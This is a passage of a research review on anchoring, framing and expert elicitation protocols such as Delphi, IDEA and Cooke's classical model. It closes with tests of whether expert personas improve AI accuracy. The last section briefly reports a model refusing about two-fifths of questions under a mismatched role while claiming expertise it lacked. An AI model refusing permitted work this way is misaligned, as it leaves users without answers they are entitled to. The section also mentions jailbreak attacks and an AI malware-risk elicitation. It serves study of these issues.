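Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Answers after high and low anchors differed by d = 0.91, or by 0.62 when they corrected for selective publication. Their estimates for the two random-demand experiments are 0.71 and 0.80, but those experiments had only 39 and 52 participants, so the true effects could be anywhere from near zero to about 1.4.

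*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, is the largest review and covers anchoring in every field. It analysed 2,601 effect sizes and found an average effect of 0.825, on a scale almost identical to d. The effect remained large after correction for publication bias, but it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number. The dice experiment is therefore good evidence that a meaningless number can influence professionals, but a poor guide to how much it usually does. An agency should worry more about plausible numbers, such as a minister's target or last year's estimate.

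The evidence on whether expertise reduces anchoring is mixed. In the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues reviewed, anchors moved professionals slightly less than lay people (d = 0.84 compared with 0.94), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the professional group included law students. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* found no benefit from experience, and Englich notes that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but more certain of their answers.

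Experiments that measure participants' knowledge or add to it are more encouraging. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers fixed their plans in advance. Participants who were given expertise in a perceptual estimation task were less influenced by anchors than novices were. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which had 1,968 participants, those who felt they knew more about the subject also showed smaller anchoring effects.

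These results may be compatible, because people can learn the correct answer to a perceptual estimate, but even a judge with 15 years of experience has had no correct sentence for a shoplifter to learn. If so, knowledge of the particular quantity, rather than seniority, protects people from anchors. A poultry scientist might then resist an anchor about how common salmonella is in flocks, but follow one about the chance that an untried vaccination rule will work.

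Researchers also disagree about whether an anchor changes what people believe. According to one theory, considering whether nine months is the right sentence brings to mind reasons for a harsh sentence. The last experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* supports this, since incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high sentencing demand. According to another theory, the anchor affects only how people use the scale, so six months seems short after someone has mentioned nine. The judge would then choose a different number without changing their view of the crime. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found more support for a third, older theory, in which people start from the anchor and adjust too little.

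### Answer categories and ranges

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) showed that the probabilities people assign depend on how the question divides the possible outcomes. They argue that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. As a result, an outcome gets a higher total probability when the question splits it into more categories.

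Suppose the expert on the poultry rule believes there is a 45% chance that salmonella cases will fall by at least 20%. In a simple version of Fox and Clemen's account, the expert's stated answer moves a third of the way from this belief towards giving every category on the form the same probability. If k of the form's n categories cover falls of at least 20%, the stated probability of such a fall is ⅔ × 45% + ⅓ × k/n.

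| Categories on the form | Equal share for success | Stated probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fall under 20%; fall of 20% or more | 1/2 | 47% |
| Fall under 20%; 20% to 30%; 30% to 40%; over 40% | 3/4 | 55% |
| No fall; fall under 10%; 10% to 20%; 20% or more | 1/4 | 38% |

In the first two rows, "fall under 20%" includes no fall at all. If the rule is worth adopting in a region only when the figure is above 40%, the region would adopt it after using either of the first two forms but reject it after using the third. The expert's belief is the same with all three forms, and nobody has mentioned a number that could be taken as a suggestion.

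Fox and Clemen found that the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, a result also seen in some of the anchoring experiments. But leading experts in decision analysis also showed the bias, so knowing about probability was not enough to prevent it.

Experts who are asked for a range tend to give one that is too narrow. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,000 stock market forecasts from senior finance executives. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges contained it.

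Greater experience can make people's estimated ranges less reliable. In a 1998 experiment, 69 experts and 72 novices estimated the market value of a house and gave a range for it. The experts agreed with one another more closely than the novices did, but their ranges were less likely to include the actual sale price. A client who saw several similar estimates with narrow ranges could easily mistake the agreement for accuracy.

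Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that people were less overconfident when they gave the low and high ends of a range in answer to separate questions rather than a single one. This may be because each question makes people think about a different way they could be wrong.

### Fingerprints and irrelevant case information

Itiel Dror and David Charlton (2006) tested whether information about a case could affect fingerprint examiners, who seem less exposed to these problems because they compare two images rather than make forecasts. They gave six experienced examiners eight pairs of prints each, all from cases that the same examiner had judged years before. The examiners did not know they had seen the prints before. Half of the pairs came with information that pointed away from the earlier decision, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time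 of the crime.

Four of the six examiners contradicted at least one of their own earlier decisions. The examiners changed 4 of the 24 decisions that came with background information and 2 of the 24 that came without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment is often cited as proof of contextual bias. The experiment is better evidence that examiners are sometimes inconsistent even when no one has tried to influence them.

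The evidence for contextual bias comes from the later research. Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko (2019) reviewed experiments on forensic analysts in many disciplines. Information about the suspect or the crime affected the analysts' conclusions in 9 of the 11 studies that tested it. This count shows that the effect is common but gives little indication of its size.

Expertise may partly protect against bias. When Glenn Langenburg and colleagues (2009) gave fingerprint experts biasing information, the experts reached fewer definite conclusions but did not make more errors. Novices did tend to make errors, especially when the information pointed to a wrong answer. But an expert who becomes more cautious is still responding to something other than the prints, and an inconclusive report can deprive a court of useful evidence.

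A confession is relevant to whether the suspect is guilty, but it counts as irrelevant information for a fingerprint examiner because the court will count it twice if it influences the examiner's conclusion. Suppose the confession favours guilt 10 to 1 and the prints alone favour it 3 to 1. If the two are independent, the court should multiply them and get 30 to 1. But an examiner who has let the confession strengthen the conclusion might report the prints as 30 to 1, and the court would then multiply by 10 again and reach 300 to 1.

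### When wording carries information

Some psychologists reply that people are often right to respond to a frame, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003) asked people to describe a cup filled to the halfway line. They tended to call it half full if it had been empty before, and half empty if it had been full. Speakers showed a similar pattern when choosing whether to describe a medical treatment by its survival rate or its mortality rate. Listeners correctly guessed from the description what the speaker was comparing the cup or treatment with.

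Someone who hears that a vaccine "fails in 20% of flocks" may reasonably suspect that other vaccines fail less often. Suppose colleagues use this wording 60% of the time when the vaccine is worse than the usual one, and 30% of the time when it is better. The wording then favours "worse" by 2 to 1, so a listener who thought the vaccine was 50% likely to be worse should raise that to 67%. But if their agency's template always gives the failure rate, the wording is equally likely in both cases and the listener should stay at 50%.

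The same argument applies to anchors. A plaintiff who demands more may have suffered more, and a prosecutor who asks for nine months may have good reasons. Englich accepts that such inferences affect people in practice, but points out that they can't explain the dice experiment, where no one had chosen the number. There is also evidence against this explanation in civil cases. Bystranowski and colleagues cite Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein (1996), who found that a larger demand increased the damages without making the injury seem more severe. Englich notes that a larger demand also made people think the defendant was more likely to have caused the injury, though the size of a demand is poor evidence of who caused the harm.

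Part of the average anchoring effect probably comes from people treating the anchor as information, since anchors have less influence when people have less reason to trust them. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found this by varying how informative the anchors were, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* similarly found weaker effects for random numbers. However, *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* found no effect of relevance in either of its experiments, so this explanation is not settled.

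In McNeil's experiment the researchers decided who read which version, so the wording carried no information about the lung cancer treatments. The physicians didn't know that, and some may have taken the wording as a hint from a colleague. An experimenter could separate this inference from error by telling participants that a coin flip chose the wording. If the gap in their answers disappeared, they had been inferring the speaker's opinion from the wording. Any gap that remained would be an error, because participants would know the wording was random.

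## Trials of protocols meant to reduce bias in human experts

When an agency consults several experts, a protocol sets in advance what they read, whether they talk to one another and how the agency combines their answers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reviewed three established protocols: the Sheffield framework (SHELF), the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model. In all three, experts give their first answers privately, which keeps them from deferring to a dominant colleague. The reviewers knew of no trial large enough to show which protocol works best.

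Most trials test whether a group's answer is closer to the truth than an individual's. A group can pass that test and still be as biased as its members. Suppose each expert's error has two parts, a bias b that everyone shares and an independent personal error with standard deviation σ. The average of n experts then has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, so adding experts shrinks only the second term.

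Suppose the true probability is 50%, and consultants for the vaccine maker lean 13 points towards their client and each have a personal error of 15 points. One consultant's estimate is typically off by about 20 points, the average of ten by 14, and the average of a thousand still by 13. If five of the ten work for the farmers' association instead and lean 13 points the other way, the biases cancel and the typical error falls below 5 points. An agency can count on this only if both sides have equal numbers and lean equally far.

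### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the same question to experts who never meet, collects their estimates and often their reasons, and returns an anonymous summary. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. The average or median of the last round is the group's estimate. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information because the experts don't meet. The facilitator therefore has some influence over what the panel believes.

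Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of earlier experiments. Delphi groups beat the simple average of judgments from people who had not interacted in 12 studies, lost in 2 and tied in 2. They beat ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies, lost in 1 and tied in 2. If Delphi made no difference, chance would produce a record at least as good as 12 to 2 less than 1% of the time, and one at least as good as 5 to 1 about 11% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats averaging is therefore fairly strong, though the count doesn't show by how much. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, and they warn that the laboratory versions differed from the original in important ways.

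### SHELF

In SHELF, the experts first study a common file of evidence. Each then privately states a median and a range, or a few other points of a probability distribution. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. After discussing the differences, the experts try to agree on the distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Later descriptions of the method allow an average if they can't agree.

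The impartial observer is in effect a neutral role assigned to the whole group. Spamann's reminder to be neutral had little effect on law students, but SHELF goes further by having experts argue about what such an observer would believe. Nobody seems to have tested SHELF with experts working for opposing sides, and there is little evidence even of its general accuracy. Hanea and colleagues describe a study by Williams and colleagues (2020) as the first validation. It had three experts, whose agreed judgment was better than their three initial estimates.

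### IDEA and the four-step question

In the IDEA protocol, experts discuss their answers but don't try to reach consensus. They investigate the question and answer alone, see one another's answers under code names, discuss them with a facilitator, and then answer alone again. The analyst averages the second-round answers. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants and advise holding back background data until after the first round, because experts may anchor on it.

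For quantities, the protocol asks four things in a fixed order. An expert on the poultry rule might answer as follows:

1. What is the lowest plausible fall in salmonella cases? 5%.
2. What is the highest plausible fall? 35%.
3. What is your best guess? 20%.
4. How sure are you that the truth lies between your limits? 60%.

Asking for the limits first makes the expert think about extreme outcomes before settling on a best guess. The analyst then stretches or shrinks everyone's range to the same level of confidence, usually 80%. If B is the best guess, L the lower limit and C the stated confidence, the new lower limit is B − (B − L) × 80/C. In this example, this gives 20 − 15 × 80/60 = 0%, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 40%. The formula is convenient but rough, so experts can change their limits in the second round if the new range looks wrong.

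Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested this format in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 specialists in public health or ecology. After adjustment to 80% confidence, the specialists' ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but less so than people in earlier research. Two of the studies compared the format with a three-question version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step version did better by d = 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the benefit could be large or close to zero.

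To estimate the probability of a single event, such as the poultry rule meeting its target, experts using IDEA give their lowest probability, their highest and their best guess. Hanea and colleagues find it sensible to think that asking for limits improves the best guess, but say the idea has not been tested enough.

Two notable trials have tested the whole protocol. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used it in a forecasting tournament on world politics, where it did well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, recruited 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, divided them at random into eight groups and asked 14 questions about coming events on the reef,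 such as sea temperatures and coral bleaching. Group averages almost always beat individuals, and both improved after discussion.

The second finding is weaker than it looks because every group had a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from simply thinking again. Eighteen people also dropped out between the rounds.

Discussion is good at catching errors that people are glad to correct. In one group asked about crown-of-thorns starfish, all but one of the experts expected at most 0.5 per survey tow, but the remaining estimate raised the group's average to 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The surveyors later counted 0.14. Another participant in the trial had written 60 and changed it to 0.6 on realising the mistake. An expert who has spent a week building a client's case may be less willing to change their mind.

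Researchers now use the protocol to estimate risks from AI. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. The experts had 15 minutes per question, including five for discussion, and seven answered every question. They put the probability at 30% to 35% for the models of the time.

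The organisers had told the experts at the start that the baseline without a model was 25%. The experts needed a baseline to judge how much a model adds, but this figure may also have anchored them, and the workshop had no group with a different baseline. The organisers also discarded two experts' answers after learning that those experts had misread the question. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) have since built IDEA into a general procedure for estimating AI risks.

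### Cooke's classical model

Age, experience and reputation are poor predictors of who will estimate well. Burgman argues in the University of Cambridge summary that agencies can identify good estimators only by testing them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, built a protocol on that idea. Experts answer the agency's real questions and a set of test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, and gives more weight to the estimates of experts who did well on them.

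For each quantity, an expert states three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions should fall into the bins in those proportions. The analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bins and multiplies the total by 2N, where s is the actual share of true answers in a bin, p is the expected share and N is the number of test questions.

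The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Analysts read it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An information score rewards narrow ranges. The product of the two scores determines an expert's weight, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two experts on the poultry rule each answer ten test questions. Expert B gives narrower ranges than the other, but half of the true answers fall outside them. The information scores are invented, and there is no cut-off.

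| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins (expected: 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5) | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.021 |
| Performance weight | 95% | 5% |
| Probability that the rule works | 45% | 80% |

The combined probability is 62.5% with equal weights and about 47% with performance weights (0.95 × 45% + 0.05 × 80%). The region should adopt the rule only if the probability is above 60%, so it would adopt the rule under equal weights and reject it under performance weights.

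Such lopsided weights are normal, because the calibration score drops steeply as misses accumulate. They also rest on very little data. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's (2015) warning that ten questions can't establish whether someone is calibrated, and their estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

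The formula also assumes that the test questions are independent. If all ten concerned salmonella in the same unusually hot summer, one surprise could make a good expert miss most of them. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated related questions and found that the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

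A simple correction replaces N with the effective number of questions. If the ten questions in the poultry example counted as only five, the calibration scores would rise to 0.86 and 0.15. The weights would be 70% and 30%, and the combined probability would be 56% instead of 47%.

### The dispute over performance weights

Cooke and Louis Goossens published the results of 45 studies in 2008. In 44 of them, weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and Goossens compared the two methods using the same formula and test questions that had set the performance weights, which gave those weights an advantage.

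A fair test of performance weights needs questions that were not used to set them, but the answers to an agency's real questions rarely become known. Researchers have therefore used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. Robert Clemen tried this first, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Later researchers used the same approach and got two results, one favouring performance weights and one showing no significant difference.

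Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast on the omitted tail. Every omitted toss shifts the weights towards the expert who was worse at predicting it.

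In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) used about four-fifths of each study's questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. In a study with ten questions, for example, they set the weights on every possible set of eight and tested them on the other two. Their data came from 33 professional studies, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies on the questions used to set the weights, and in 26 of the 33 on new questions. If the two methods were equally good, the second result would have a probability of about 0.001. The typical advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 on the original questions to 1.4 on new ones.

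Performance weights outperformed equal weights on new questions overall because they gave much more informative ranges. Their calibration score was lower, at about three quarters of the value for equal weights, so someone who cares mainly about avoiding overconfidence could read the same results as a case for equal weights. Performance weights also did clearly worse in some studies, and in one they scored less than half as well as equal weights on new questions.

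Cooke was defending his own method with its own scoring formula, so independent measures matter. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) compared how close each method's median came to the truth, and performance weights were closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. The predictions reused the same few studies in different combinations, so their number overstates the strength of the evidence. On balance, the evidence favours performance weights when good test questions exist, but the benefit is moderate.

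Testing experts is useful even if the agency then weights them equally. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate. Calleo's result suggests that related questions caused some of the failures, but probably not most.

How the agency averages the experts' estimates also affects the result. IDEA usually averages the experts' lower limits and upper limits separately. If one expert says 0 to 10 and another says 90 to 100, this gives a range of 45 to 55, which both consider wrong. Averaging their probability distributions instead would keep both possibilities. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of the 33 studies, averaging the limits gave ranges that failed a test of statistical accuracy. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this problem but keep the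 method in their guide because it is quick and participants understand it.

### Training and teams

The largest randomised trial of forecasting methods came from a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began in 2011. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in groups. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that both training and teamwork improved accuracy. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) later found that training of about an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the tournament's four years.

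The project also put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, and these "superforecasters" did better still. Members were chosen for their past performance, so this was not a randomised test of teamwork. Colson and Cooke see the result as support for performance weighting, since picking the top 2% in effect gives everyone else a weight of zero.

The trial is strong evidence that training reduces ordinary errors, but nobody was paying these forecasters to favour an outcome. A consultant with a client may have a reason to favour one, and Babcock and Loewenstein's warning to negotiators did not solve that problem. Hanea and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously measured the effect of training in elicitation workshops, and they list whether debiasing works among the open questions. In a set of slides, *Structured expert judgement*, the risk analyst Tim Bedford says from experience that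 training helps a bit, weighting helps a bit more, and having good experts discuss their reasons helps a lot.

### Assigned dissent and competing hypotheses

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a group's preferred view. In a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk (1990) found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after receiving only an expert's recommendation. A related method, in which someone presents a complete rival plan, had no clear advantage over the recommendation alone. Most of these experiments used business decisions, so they provide little evidence about whether dissent makes probability estimates more accurate.

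Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared three versions of an assigned devil's advocate with a group member who really disagreed. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. In a companion experiment from the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may find it easy to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker is playing a part.

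A devil's advocate is also assigned a side to argue, and in Engel and Glöckner's experiment, twenty minutes of preparing one side's case was enough to shift students' predictions. An agency that appoints a devil's advocate should use the arguments but leave the advocate's probability estimate out of the average. It might do better to recruit someone who already disagrees.

Writing out rival explanations is another way to force dissent. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the analysis of competing hypotheses, the matrix method that Otzipka and Volbert later tried with credibility experts. The analysts worked on a problem where the correct probabilities could be calculated. Those trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made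 judgments less consistent and less accurate.

In the same line of work, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who used the matrix gave slightly less accurate probabilities than those who did not. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the mean error by 61%.

### Hiding the client and ordering the evidence

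Christopher Robertson, a law professor, has proposed that an intermediary choose the expert and pass on the file without naming the client, so that the expert doesn't know which side is paying and can't lean towards it. The case for this is strong but mostly indirect. Murrie and colleagues showed that knowing which side they are working for changes the scores forensic experts give, but their experiment had no group of experts who weren't told the side.

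Joseph Gitlin and colleagues (2004) compared two sets of readings of 492 chest X-rays from asbestos litigation. Doctors working for plaintiffs' lawyers had reported lung abnormalities in 96% of the X-rays. Independent readers who did not know where the X-rays came from reported them in under 5%. Blinding can't explain the whole difference, because the lawyers had chosen their doctors and could have dropped any who reported too few abnormalities.

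Hiding the client would not stop lawyers from shopping for opinions either. A lawyer could commission several blind reports and use only the most favorable, so the intermediary would also have to disclose how many the lawyer had requested. Lawyers might still accept the scheme because blinded experts can be more persuasive. Robertson and David Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a staged malpractice trial and found that a blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. The experiment did not test whether blinded experts' opinions are less biased.

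Sometimes experts eventually need the information that could bias them. For forensic laboratories, Itiel Dror and colleagues (2015) proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner records the features of the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. Other relevant case information comes later, and the examiner documents any change to the original analysis. The experiments on context described earlier give good reason to expect the procedure to help, but they mostly tested how the information harms judgment, and few researchers have tested the full procedure.

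The negotiation experiment in *Creating Convergence* provides the most direct evidence that role effects depend on when people learn their role. Participants who read the file before learning their side showed no bias. An agency could use the same order by collecting estimates from outside experts before telling them which organisation they will advise. This would not work for the vaccine maker's own staff, who know their employer before they open the file.

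### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Disclosing an advisor's conflict of interest leaves the conflict in place, so the recipient has to allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Estimators saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisors could inspect the jar closely and suggest a figure. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. The experimenters told estimators about the conflict for half of the second group.

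| Advisor's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When the conflict of interest was disclosed, advisors gave figures that were $4.00 higher. Estimators discounted the advice by only $2.67 more than they did without disclosure, and they earned less than when they did not know about the conflict. Advisors may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

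Guessing coins is very different from giving professional advice, where an advisor has a reputation to protect. Disclosure may also help when advisors can decline the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisors were more likely to avoid a conflict if they would have to disclose it. A rule that consultants must name their clients could therefore improve advice by changing which clients they accept, but the agency shouldn't expect to correct the bias by subtracting a few points.

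### The steps ranked by strength of evidence

This ranking puts the steps with the most and best evidence of benefit first, whatever problem they address. The last column is separate from the ranking because a step may have good evidence that it reduces noise but never have been tested against bias toward a client.

| Step | Main evidence of benefit | Problem tested | Tested against role effects? |
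|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, feedback, revision and averaging | Rowe and Wright's review; the reef trial | Noise and misunderstanding | No |
| Forecaster training and teams | Large randomised tournament | General forecasting error | No |
| Performance weights | 33 studies, scored on new questions | Poor calibration and wide ranges | No |
| Four-step question | Three small studies | Overconfidence | No |
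| Learning the side after reading the file | One negotiation experiment | Bias towards one's own side | Yes |
| Hiding the client | Asbestos X-rays; indirect support from Murrie's experiment | Bias towards the client | Only indirectly |
| Revealing case information in sequence | Experiments on the harm from context | Irrelevant case information | No, apart from the order of role and file |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Laboratory meta-analysis; sincere dissent did better | Poor group decisions | No |
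| Matrix of competing hypotheses | No reliable benefit | Confirmation bias; allegiance | Yes, without success |
| Disclosing a conflict | Made advice worse in the coin experiment | Biased advice from a paid advisor | Yes, and it backfired |

The best-supported steps were tested on people with no side to defend. Among people assigned to a side, listing the weaknesses of their own case had the best results, but none of the four protocols includes this as a standard step. A trial could close much of this gap in the evidence by randomly telling half of an IDEA panel that they work for the vaccine maker and half that they work for the farmers, and measuring how far apart the two halves' judgments are before and after discussion.

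## Does an expert role make AI more accurate? Tests with known answers

Guides to using AI models often recommend giving the model an expert role, such as "you are an expert epidemiologist". In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found this advice in guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasoning is that a model has learned from both good and bad writing, so a role that usually goes with good work should steer it towards better answers. Researchers can test this with questions whose answers they know.

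### Early tests

The practice of giving AI models expert roles spread soon after ChatGPT's release, and some early experiments supported it. Aobo Kong and colleagues (2024), for example, reported that role-play prompts improved models' reasoning. But the early research was narrow. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found 21 papers that used roles to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and some never compared prompts with and without a role.

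In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test, giving 162 roles to models from four families and asking 2,410 factual questions. On average, adding a role did not improve accuracy. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy considerably, but the researchers' methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than choosing one at random.

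That hindsight gain is weaker evidence for roles than it looks. Suppose three roles each have an independent 60% chance of answering any question correctly. At least one will be right on about 94% of questions (1 − 0.4³), so picking the best role for each question afterwards would score about 94% even though the roles are equally good.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 27 sets of questions. Expert roles usually made no significant difference, though they helped on some sets and hurt on others. The most specific roles gave the best results on average, but another model had written them after reading each question. Telling a model it is an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" hints at how to solve the problem, so some of the gain may have come from the hint.

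Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, did more harm, lowering accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The researchers scored each model on the worst of twelve names or six colours, which exaggerates the harm from a typical one, but a separate analysis of all the names and colours also found significant average losses. Each detail added to an AI advisor's biography therefore risks making its answers less accurate.

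### Matched, mismatched and ignorant roles

Basil and colleagues tested six commercial models from OpenAI and Google on two difficult sets of multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and people with PhDs in the relevant subject get about 65% right. The other set had 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, with ten options per question. The researchers asked each question 25 times under each prompt.

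On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model. Matching the role to the subject didn't help either. Models told to act as a "world-class expert" in physics did no better on physics questions than the baseline. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles produced no significant gain in five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained about 9 points from an engineering role and similar or smaller amounts from four other roles. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain.

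Low-knowledge roles often reduced accuracy. The researchers told models to be a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. All three roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The young child role, however, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by almost 10 points. With dozens of comparisons, one or two such results are likely to appear by chance.

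It makes sense that a role can lower accuracy more easily than raise it, because a model can imitate someone who knows less than it does, but a role doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. A role could still help a model use knowledge it would otherwise fail to apply, but these results suggest that this rarely happens on exam questions.

Mismatched roles caused a different problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a role from an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs, typically saying it lacked the expertise. If it would otherwise answer 70% of questions correctly, refusing that often at random would cut its score to about 40%. A human economist is right to decline a physics question, but assigning a model the role of economist doesn't remove any of the physics information it has.

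The baseline prompt in this experiment used the test's standard instructions, which already called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The experiment therefore shows only that an expert title adds little beyond that generic compliment. It didn't compare either one with a prompt that had neither.

### A 2026 test that found harm

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They used MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 71.6% without an assigned role, 68.0% with a minimal role such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a role description of about 150 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

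They suggest that the loss comes from the way models are trained. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, adopt a tone and refuse harmful requests. A role may activate this later training and interfere with the recall of facts. This would explain why longer roles reduced accuracy more, and why models better trained to follow system prompts tended to lose more accuracy.

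It would also explain why roles helped with some other tasks. On MT-Bench, where another AI model grades written answers from 1 to 10, expert roles raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered the score for coding by 0.65. Assigning the role of safety monitor raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on one set of attacks designed to trick models into giving harmful answers.

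The MT-Bench results are weak evidence about accuracy. Each category has only ten questions, and the reported uncertainty in the coding scores is about as large as the difference between them. Presentation also affects the grades. In one example, a model given the role of a professional writer added a subject line and more specific requests to an email, which raised its grade from 7 to 9. A client might well prefer that email, but better presentation would not make a risk estimate more accurate.

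### Why the two tests disagree

Neither test supports using an expert role to get more accurate answers to factual questions. Basil and colleagues mostly found no reliable change in accuracy from expert roles, while Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell in all five models for which they published full results.

| Test | Models | How the researchers scored answers | Effect of expert roles on accuracy |
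|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Four families | Factual questions | No average gain |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Nine open-weight models, small to large | Answers the model wrote | Usually no significant change |
| Basil and colleagues | Six commercial models | Answers the model wrote, 25 runs per question | No reliable gain |
| Hu and colleagues | Five small open-weight models | Most probable answer letter | Loss in all five |

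The scoring method probably explains part of the disagreement. For each MMLU question, Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and counted the most probable letter as its answer, so the model never wrote out a response. A role could change those probabilities without changing the answer the model would give if it could reason first.

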